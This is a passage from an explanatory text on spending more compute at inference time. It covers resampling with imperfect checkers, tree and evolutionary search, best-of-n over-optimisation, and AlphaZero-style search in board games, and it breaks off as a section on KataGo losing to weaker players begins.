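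A geometry experiment two years later showed the same pattern with a selector trained for the task. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave 441 hard problems to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on geometry solutions. A second trained model scored each candidate, and the system chose the answer with the largest total weight. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 37.9 to 38.0 percent.

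Most of the new correct answers appeared too rarely for the weighted vote to choose them. The vote chose the correct answer 4.9 percent of the time when it appeared only once among the 16 candidates, and 75.6 percent of the time when it appeared at least three times. Taking the single highest-scoring candidate worked better for the rare answers, at 14.8 percent, but worse for the common ones. Yue and Qu also had a language model review the reasoning behind 195 correct answers, and it judged that the given facts supported only 12 of the derivations. Some of these judgments may be too strict, since about 12 percent of all the rejections concerned facts that the text description of the figure did not specify. Even so, coverage of numerical answers probably overstates how often this model could solve the geometry.

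When a sound checker such as Lean can test every candidate, one correct candidate is enough to solve a problem, so the success rate equals coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. If the checker accepts some wrong candidates, its errors limit how much additional attempts can help.

### Fifty steps in a row

So far each attempt has been a single unit that is either right or wrong. But many tasks consist of a long series of steps, and repeating the whole series on each attempt becomes very wasteful.

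Suppose a task has 50 steps, the system gets each one right with probability 90 percent, and one mistake ruins the result. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If a checker can judge only the finished result, the system needs about 194 full runs on average, or 9,700 steps. If the checker can judge each step as the system takes it, and the system can repeat a wrong step without starting over, each step takes 1/0.9 tries on average. The whole task then takes about 56 steps, including repeats.

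Checks at intermediate points also help a great deal. If s is the number of steps and the system checks after every m of them, the average total is

s / p^m

where p is now the chance that a single step is correct.

| When the checker can judge the work | Average number of steps needed |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | about 9,700 |
| Every 25 steps | about 700 |
| Every 10 steps | about 143 |
| Every 5 steps | about 85 |
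| After each step | about 56 |

The proposer is equally good in every row, so the savings come entirely from detecting mistakes earlier, before the system builds more work on them.

The step checker doesn't have to be perfect if there is a good test at the end. If it accepts every correct step but also accepts a fifth of the wrong ones, a full run succeeds about a third of the time, so the task takes about three runs, or roughly 160 steps in total. Without the final test, about two-thirds of the delivered results would be wrong.

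Even without a checker, a system can choose the answer to each step by voting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sampled each step repeatedly until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes. In the 50-step example, a lead of three votes would make each step correct at least 729 times in 730. The whole task would succeed about 93 percent of the time and take fewer than 190 samples. Meyerson and colleagues showed that with a fixed p above one half, the number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

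They applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a small OpenAI model made all of them without error. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were often wrong and tended to share the same mistakes. But the researchers put the puzzle's strategy in every prompt to test execution separately from insight, so the result shows that repetition can make the execution of a known plan extremely reliable but gives no evidence about finding the plan. Voting also fails on any step where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one.

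### Tree search, evolution and revision

Several search methods are meant to achieve the savings in the table when no exact step checker exists. They differ in what they reuse from earlier attempts and in the feedback they need.

*Tree search* extends promising partial solutions in several ways and abandons the rest. It therefore has to score unfinished work, usually with a model trained to judge individual reasoning steps. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that in theory tree search is more efficient than parallel sampling but not fundamentally more capable. In the 50-step task, for instance, a full run could also produce the solution found by retrying steps, but only once in 194 attempts.

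The efficiency of tree search depends on how accurately steps are scored. If a correct first step scores lower than a plausible wrong one, the search may abandon the only good branch. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree searches guided by such scores did no better on mathematics than sampling whole solutions and taking the highest-scoring one, despite generating considerably more text. The scores were less accurate on problems unlike those in the scorer's training data. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) reports that tree search can use more than ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

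*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of complete solutions, favours those with better scores and prompts the model to combine or improve them. The score must distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one, because if it only recorded pass or fail, every solution would score the same until one passed.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on travel plans that had to satisfy a budget and many other conditions. A program scored each plan and described the conditions the plan broke, and the model used this feedback to write the next version. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded on 5.6 percent of the tasks with one attempt, 55.6 percent with up to 800 independent attempts and 95.6 percent with this evolutionary search, also limited to 800 plans. On a meeting-planning task the gain over independent attempts was smaller, from 69.4 to 85.0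 percent. The independent attempts used the program only to recognise a successful plan, so these gains reflect the detailed feedback as well as the evolutionary method.

*Serial revision* improves one candidate repeatedly. Its advantage is that p can change from one try to the next. If the chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, given that the earlier tries failed, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

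Suppose p, the chance that a try succeeds, starts at 1 percent and doubles with each error message. At least one of seven tries then succeeds 82 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent if p stays at 1 percent. Without useful feedback, p may not rise, and it may fall if the model keeps building on a mistaken idea. Lee and colleagues rarely saw improvement after 80 rounds of revision, so for comparison they ran ten separate threads instead of one long one.

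Revision can also work without an outside checker if the model can recognise good parts of its own drafts. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) had a model write several drafts in parallel, condense them into a short summary and use that to write the next round. When the model was trained for this procedure, the gains over a single long answer reached 11 percent on one year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 9 percent on the next year's. The comparison held the sequential budget equal, so the parallel drafts could use additional computation.

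Elaborate methods do not always beat simple ones, even when good scores are available. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system for writing programs, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical optimisation problems, at $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which showed the model its earlier working programs, chosen at random regardless of score, matched or beat it on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have affected individual results.

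Knowledge about the problem made a clearer difference. On a task of packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached the best result from earlier work in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, and in one of three without them. On another problem, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of functions. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482.

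## Checking: what happens when a wrong answer can pass

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 programs for one task, and 100 of them are right. All 100 pass the unit tests, but so do 5 percent of the 900 wrong programs, which is another 45. A user who receives one of the 145 passing programs therefore has a 69 percent chance of getting one that works. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs are right, about 50 wrong ones also pass, and the chance falls to 17 percent.

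In general, let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and f the checker's false-positive rate. A candidate is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Therefore

accuracy of accepted answers = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of tries does not appear in this formula. The system discards each rejected candidate and the next one has the same chances, so an answer accepted on the 500th try is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. More tries only raise the chance that the system delivers an answer at all. Iyengar gives the chance of delivering a right answer within N tries as the accuracy above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the checker accepts any one candidate. With p at 1 percent, t at 100 percent and f at 5 percent, ten tries deliver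 a right answer 8 percent of the time. A hundred tries raise this to 17 percent, and it is still 17 percent after a million.

The table shows the accuracy of accepted answers when the checker accepts every right candidate.

| False-positive rate | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

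Users can trust an answer that passes the check only if the false-positive rate is far below p, the chance that a single try is correct. People most need many tries on problems where p is small, so search requires the best checkers on those problems. A proof checker for formal mathematics can be accurate enough, but most unit tests and human or machine judges cannot.

Rejecting right answers does less harm than passing wrong ones. If f, the share of wrong answers that pass, is zero, a checker that rejects half of the right answers only doubles the average number of tries. If f is above zero, lowering t, the share of right answers that pass, also reduces accuracy, because passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f.

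### Weak models and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the checker, but counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in extended versions of both sets. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

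In one typical error, a model had to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Unlimited resampling would reach an accuracy equal to the share of accepted programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling was lower for weaker models, and that the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling against these tests would have let them catch up. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

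Wrong programs from strong models seem more likely to pass tests than wrong programs from weak ones. When Iyengar measured f on the HumanEval data, it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. (Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is a different quantity from f.) Strong models' mistakes may be subtler and so harder for a few tests to catch. A weak model's accepted programs are still less trustworthy, because it writes so few right ones. For example, if a weak model has p at 5 percent and f at 1.5 percent, 78 percent of its accepted programs would be right, compared with 95 percent for a strong model with p at 85 percent and f at 31 percent.

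The ceiling depends on the tests, and better tests would raise it. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, but a system working on a new task often has to generate its own. They expect that relying on generated tests could widen the gap between weak and strong models, though they did not investigate this.

### How many tries are worthwhile when errors are costly

A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a benefit of 1 to each right answer, a penalty between 0 and 8 to each wrong one, and zero to delivering nothing. They then calculated the best limit on the number of tries, treating computation as free. When the penalty was four times the benefit, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown.

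This is consistent with the formula, in which the number of tries makes no difference, because the formula describes a single task and the tasks in a collection vary in difficulty. The system finishes the easy tasks within a few tries, so its later tries go mostly to hard ones, where p is low and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In the model, 58 percent of tasks are easy (p = 87 percent) and 42 percent are hard (p = 13 percent). The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These numbers imply the following.

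| Try | Share of unfinished tasks that are hard | Accuracy of answers accepted on this try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, another try is worthwhile only while the accuracy in the last column exceeds c/(1 + c). When c is 1, the threshold is 50 percent and the system should stop after two tries. When c is 4, the threshold is 80 percent, which allows one try. When c is 10, it is 91 percent, and the system should not attempt the tasks.

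The best number of tries varies more between real models than this suggests. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose only gradually, so it was worth making many more tries when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also had no evidence about how the harm from a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one in practice. That ratio is presumably much higher for security software than for a script that someone will run once and inspect.

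### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

Many checkers give each answer a score, and the user sets the threshold for passing. Raising the threshold lowers f, but it also lowers t and makes the search longer. A graph of t against f at every threshold is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The checker accepts everything at the curve's top right corner and almost nothing at its bottom left.

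In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that for a given question, this curve and p together determine the accuracy at every budget. As the budget grows, the system can use a stricter threshold and moves towards the bottom left corner. The formula for the accuracy it finally reaches is the same as before, with t/f replaced by the slope of the curve at that corner. If p is 10 percent, a slope of 20 gives a limit of 69 percent and a slope of 100 gives 92 percent. The limit is 100 percent only if some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

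The same limit applies to *best-of-n* selection, in which the system generates n candidates and delivers the highest-scoring one. Dorner and colleagues showed that resampling until a candidate passes the threshold is usually more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of samples, but the advantage disappears at large budgets.

With few samples, the threshold has to be lenient, so results depend on how well the checker removes the worst candidates, whereas with many samples they depend on how well it ranks the handful at the top. A checker may be good at recognising nonsense but poor at telling a correct proof from a persuasive wrong one. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, the results up to any fixed budget are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0 or 100 percent. Even if a higher score from the checker always means a better chance of being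 right, it is impossible to tell from the results whether a system has stopped improving or will become perfect.

Their experiments showed a milder version of this. A small Qwen3 model answered school word problems, and two larger Qwen3 models checked its answers. Accuracy was the same with either checker when there were few samples, and a gap appeared only as the number of samples increased.

The alternative is to measure accuracy at the large budget directly, which requires generating many answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) considers a test of 100 questions with up to 64 samples each. A standard method needs 192,000 generated answers to establish the whole best-of-n curve to within about three percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and the paper's more efficient method used 79,133. The paper also examines 185 collections of scored answers, in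 which the median curve came within about three points of its highest value by the tenth sample. Most of the gain therefore usually came early, although a median is weak evidence about any particular checker.

### Selecting for the score's errors

Best-of-n selection can also pick a candidate because the checker overrates it rather than because it is good, and the overrating can be more extreme when there are more candidates. *Over-optimisation* occurs when selecting harder for a score makes the true quality worse.

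In the simplest case, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error both follow bell curves. If the two have equal variance, half of the winner's lead in score is error on average. If the error has three times the variance of quality, three quarters of the lead is error. In this model, adding candidates still improves the winner's true quality, but by less than the scores suggest.

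If a checker makes rare but large errors, searching more can lower the quality of the answer it selects. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains a feature that earns the top score however bad the answer is. Among ten candidates, the chance of finding at least one with this feature is about 0.1 percent. Among 100,000, finding one is almost certain, and the system will return it. A larger search can therefore turn a flaw too rare to appear in testing into the usual result.

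Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large scoring model played the part of the human. Its preferences served to train smaller scoring models, and the researchers then picked the best of n answers according to a small model and recorded the large model's score. For best-of-n they found

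true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers from what the model usually writes, and α and β are constants for each small scoring model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and used it to predict the results for n up to 60,000. This 60-fold increase in samples raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because d grows very slowly with n. Larger scoring models and more training data improved the true score. Bell-curve errors never make the true score fall, so they cannot fully explain the decline.

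Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons that the scoring model learned from and K is d², the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Since K is close to log n − 1, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Candidates beyond that number don't help and may cause over-optimisation. More data also helps only slowly. Under this rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the largest possible gain by about 40 percent.

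Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using scoring models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They treated the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter model as correct. The square root of log M explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation in peak gains. Plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest scoring model, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but growth in direct proportion to M fitted badly throughout. Neither experiment used human judgements as the final standard.

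Over-optimisation is not inevitable. Dorner and colleagues proved that, when answers are either right or wrong, drawing more samples can lower best-of-n accuracy only if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right over some part of the score range.

### When guidance makes search worse

When a checker guides a tree search, the risk that it discards the only good branch builds up with every step. If a solution takes 20 steps and the checker keeps the correct path with 95 percent probability at each one, the path survives to the end only 36 percent of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* likewise reports that seemingly harmless errors in a learned checker can grow during generation and cause severe failures.

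*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain resampling on school and competition mathematics, using two 7-billion-parameter models. The guided search extended each partial solution in eight ways at every step, scored the results and kept the best. The comparison held the number of finished solutions equal, but guided search generated more text for each one.

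With one finished solution, search guided by a model that scored individual steps beat plain resampling by over 20 percentage points on the school problems. With 16 solutions, resampling was ahead, and with 32 it led by about 5 points. On the competition problems, guided search trailed resampling by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions.

Guidance hurt results most on hard problems. When the scoring model estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, guided search with 32 solutions was 3 points behind on the easiest competition problems and 24 points behind on the hardest. The deficit on the hardest problems grew to 33 points when the training data excluded them. Yu and colleagues traced between 77 and 89 percent of this method's failures to steps where the scoring model discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded.

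These results measure coverage, so a user would still need a good final checker to benefit from the extra right answers that plain resampling found. Even with one, a poorly guided search can waste a lot of compute by searching thoroughly in the wrong places.

### Spending more on checking

The limits so far are for a fixed checker and a growing number of candidates. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) increased both the number of candidates and the amount of checking. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and then checked every solution up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and looked for errors. If the top three candidates scored within 5 percent of one another but had different answers, the model compared each pair 100 times, focusing on where they diverged.

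| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Chosen by repeated checking | At least one of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 7% | 27% | 53% | 73% |
| MATH (500) | 85% | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 52% | 59% | 68% | 82% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 45% | 54% | 69% | 98% |

Checking beat voting on all four tests, sometimes by a wide margin. On one competition problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the right answer, 601, so a vote would have chosen 1. The system chose 601 because that solution passed 98 percent of its checks, compared with 76 percent for the best-scoring wrong answer.

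Zhao and colleagues also found that checking became more accurate as the number of candidates increased, even when they counted only questions where at least one candidate was right. They had expected the opposite, since more candidates give the checker more chances to make a mistake. Their explanation is that a larger set is more likely to include a right solution with a clear and complete argument, which is easier for the checker to recognise.

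At full scale, the procedure used about 130 million tokens per question, which cost about $650 at the time. Discarding weak candidates early reduced the cost to $200, and using a smaller model for the checks reduced it to $12. The exact gains are uncertain because each result comes from a single run and AIME has only 15 questions.

The last column of the table shows how much room for improvement remained. On LiveBench Reasoning, the model produced at least one right answer for 98 percent of the questions, but checking at full scale, with 10,000 checks per question, selected a right answer for only 69 percent. Without special instructions, models of that period were poor checkers. On a set of difficult cases left over from these experiments, GPT-4o identified only 31 percent of wrong solutions as wrong, and o1-preview identified 69 percent. Later models may do considerably better.

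### Dividing a budget between candidates and checks

Checks use compute that could otherwise produce candidate solutions, so a system has to divide its compute budget between the two. In 2025, Singhi and colleagues proposed a rule for this: when the budget grows tenfold, the system generates about 3.7 times as many candidates and runs 2.5 times as many checks on each. Iyengar tested this rule and several simpler ones on public data and found that each did at least 2.5 percentage points worse in some setting than the best division in hindsight. Checking each candidate as often as possible was never the best policy.

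Iyengar instead proposes collecting a small sample of tasks with known answers and using it to estimate p, t and f and how they vary between tasks. These estimates are then used to calculate which division should work best. In the tests, versions of this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice on new tasks.

The best way to divide a budget between making attempts and checking them can depend on the budget's size. In one case, an agent tried to fix software bugs and a language model judged its patches. With a single attempt per bug, using the judge reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. The planner therefore used no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold for accepting patches with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more.

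### When all the checks share a blind spot

If checks made independent errors, repeating them would quickly solve the problem. Suppose 1 percent of candidate answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. Of the answers that pass one check, 17 percent are right. Requiring two checks raises this to 80 percent, and requiring three raises it to 99 percent.

Now suppose that 2 percent of wrong answers contain an error that every check misses. Then f can't fall below 2 percent and accuracy can't exceed 34 percent, however many checks the system runs. Running more checks averages out their random errors but doesn't remove the errors they share. For example, the ten tests for the second-largest number all missed the faulty program because none of their lists had a repeated maximum. A thousand more lists like those would miss it too, but a single list with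 a repeated maximum would expose it.

Iyengar measured how often language-model judges share errors. Eight judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for right answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong ones. The ratio t/f therefore fell slightly, and the share of problems solved remained almost unchanged.

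They worked much better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where a majority of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. More checks raise the eventual accuracy only if they increase the ratio of t to f, and whether they do depends on the task and the judges.

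The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern. On MATH, up to 50 separate checks per solution produced 457 right answers out of 500, slightly fewer than the 460 from a simple vote. The top candidates all scored close to 90 percent, so more checks of the same kind would probably have done little to separate them. Comparing the leading candidates with one another raised the total to 467 on MATH, and from 125 to 135 out of 200 on LiveBench Math. A disagreement between two solutions gives the model new information about where one of them may have gone wrong, but comparison cannot help when every leading candidate makes the same mistake.

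Using different kinds of checkers can also reduce shared errors, but not dependably. Iyengar reports results for Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak checkers. Choosing the candidate with the highest combined score gave the right answer on 86 to 93 percent of the competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81 percent for the language-model judges. On GPQA, Weaver was right on only about 43 percent of the problems, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single judgement per candidate.

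## Board games: search combined with a trained evaluator

In a board game, the rules are an exact checker for any finished game, because they determine who has won. The difficulty is that the end of the game is usually too far away for a program to reach by trying everything. Suppose a player can choose among 20 moves on each turn and a program looks 30 moves ahead, counting the moves of both sides. The number of lines of play is

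20^30 ≈ 10^39

A computer that examined 200 million positions a second would need more than 10^23 years to go through them. If the program could rule out all but two moves in every position, the number would fall to

2^30 ≈ 10^9

and the same computer would finish within seconds.

A program can rule out some moves without risk. Suppose a chess player already has one safe move and is considering another. If the opponent has a reply that wins the player's queen for nothing, the player can reject the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies. *Alpha-beta pruning*, the standard method in chess programs, applies this reasoning throughout the tree and never changes the result. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, the number of final positions falls to about 7 × 10^19, as if each player had between four and five choices per turn, and examining them would still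 take about 10,000 years.

A practical program therefore has to take risks. It stops searching long before the end of the game and estimates who is winning, and it may skip moves that look bad. The estimate comes from the *evaluator*, a checker for unfinished games. When the evaluator is wrong, the program can discard the best line, as the guided searches of Yu and colleagues did in mathematics.

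### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 100 to 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second according to its 2017 announcement, and 60,000 according to a fuller description in 2018.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second in chess | 100 to 200 million | 60,000 to 80,000 |
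| Source of the evaluator | About 8,000 features of a position, which engineers and chess experts chose | A neural network that learned from games against itself |
| How it decided what to examine | Alpha-beta pruning, with hand-written rules for following forcing moves further | The network's probability for each move |
| Openings | A book that grandmasters helped prepare | None supplied |

AlphaZero never played Deep Blue, but it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a conventional program that was much stronger than Deep Blue and examined about 60 million positions a second. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

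A slower program can look as far ahead as a faster one if it considers fewer choices at each move. At 60,000 positions a second, searching 30 moves ahead would take about five hours with two choices at each move, but about three seconds with an average of 1.5. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both relied on knowledge of chess, but people wrote most of Deep Blue's, while AlphaZero acquired its own by using compute in training.

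### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. The probabilities served as the proposer and the estimate as the checker.

The search grows a tree by about one position at a time. On each pass it starts from the current position and moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

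Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate of the positions reached so far through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier passes through the position, n is the number of those passes that took the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability and for moves that the search has rarely tried.

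Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 passes through a position. Move A has a probability of 60 percent, 80 passes and an average estimate of 0.50, so its value is 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57. Move B has a probability of 10 percent, 9 passes and an average estimate of 0.58, so its value is 0.58 + 0.10 = 0.68. The next pass therefore takes B, although the network gave A a higher probability.

After a fixed number of passes (800 in AlphaZero's training), the program chooses a move according to how many passes each move received. After the game, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the shares of passes and its estimates towards the actual result. If B received 500 of the 800 passes, B's target probability is 62.5 percent, compared with the network's original 10. The next search from a similar position starts with B ranked near the top, so it uses fewer passes on A, can look further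 along the better line, and produces better targets in turn.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) calls this an amplification process. It works because the network plays better with search than without it, so the network can learn from its own search-assisted play without human examples. The rules also let the program generate as many games as its budget allows and determine the result of each with certainty. Developers have since applied the same loop to language models, often with a less exact check of the final result.

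### Exchanging training for search

AlphaZero's strength comes from both training compute and inference compute, and Jones measured how far one can replace the other. The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and its difficulty is easy to vary by changing the board size.

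Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million games against one another, and the results gave each an *Elo* rating. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. The strongest networks also played MoHex, a program that plays these boards perfectly, so Jones could measure how far each one was from perfect play.

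Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to win about 95 percent of games against the weaker player. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much compute for perfect play. On the 9×9 board, reaching perfect play took under three hours on a single graphics processor. If the same rate continued to 19×19, which Jones did not test, perfect play would need about 280 million times as much compute as on 9×9.

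To measure the trade-off between training and search, Jones let trained 9×9 networks search between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training compute, a player needed about one-fifteenth as much search compute to reach the same playing strength. For a network of fixed size, a player that needed 225 positions per move would need 15 after ten times as much training, and one after a hundred times as much. Further training can't reduce the search below that, because the player has to evaluate at least one position to choose a move.

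This rate gives a rough estimate of how much use a system needs to justify heavy training, which Rybin says suits systems that will run often. Multiplying training compute by ten adds nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen fifteenths of the compute for all later search. It therefore reduces total compute only if the system would otherwise use at least about ten times as much compute on search over its lifetime as on its original training.

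Strength rose smoothly with compute. Jones had wondered whether there would be sudden jumps, which might indicate that a network had found some key idea, but none appeared. A simple model gives a similar pattern. Each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent draws two thirds of the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time, close to the result in Hex. With ten times as much compute, the model predicts 91 percent, somewhat below the 95 percent implied by the ratings. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence and the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar growth in strength with training compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

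### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), drew a general conclusion from results like these. He begins with the premise that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers usually design systems as if the amount available were fixed. Under that assumption, human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve them.

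Four historical observations complete the argument:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

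Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He gives learning as much credit as search, since both can use very large amounts of computation. He considers it important that Go programs learned an evaluator by playing against themselves, but says learning played no big role in the 1997 chess program. He concludes that developers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge and let the system make the discoveries.

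Chess fits these premises less well than Go does. Deep Blue's designers built thousands of features of chess positions into it, so its victory is evidence for massive search with a hand-written evaluator, but little evidence about search without human knowledge. AlphaZero is the better example because it later surpassed programs with hand-written evaluators.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the system. People designed the structure of the image-recognition networks that Sutton cites as a success so that they can recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. Learning this from examples would have taken far more training. People also choose the network for each problem, the training procedure and the data. Brooks saw failures where designers had left out useful knowledge. For example,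 one network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a speed-limit sign, a mistake that people avoid because they know stop signs are red.

Brooks's other objections concern the resources that learning requires. People often learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions. Chips were no longer improving at the old rate, and training had become too expensive for most universities. Specialised chips might help, but they would tie hardware to particular networks. Brooks proposes instead that we count all the resources a solution requires, including the human work.

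Evidence from Go partly supports Brooks. KataGo, an open-source Go program first published in 2019, uses AlphaZero's loop with many additions. Some are general improvements to the network and the training, while others are specific to Go, such as an input that marks stones vulnerable to a well-known capturing sequence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that these changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than an earlier program of the same kind. Human design can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given strength, even when search and learning produce most of that strength.

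In a later podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He was pleased that AlphaZero succeeded without human games, but said that the result "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help.

In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why such learning could not start from a language model, Sutton said that it could in principle, but that in past cases researchers had become attached to the human knowledge and lost to methods that scaled better. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. In the later Sequoia interview,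 he described language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, since the internet had let them scale enormously but contains only a finite amount of text.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" compares methods with one another. Even if he is right about which systems will be strongest when computation is plentiful, the strongest system may still fail badly in some situations, as KataGo did.

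### Losing to a weak player

In Go, players place black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. By 2022, the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human professional with a moderate amount of search, and its network alone could compete with top professionals.

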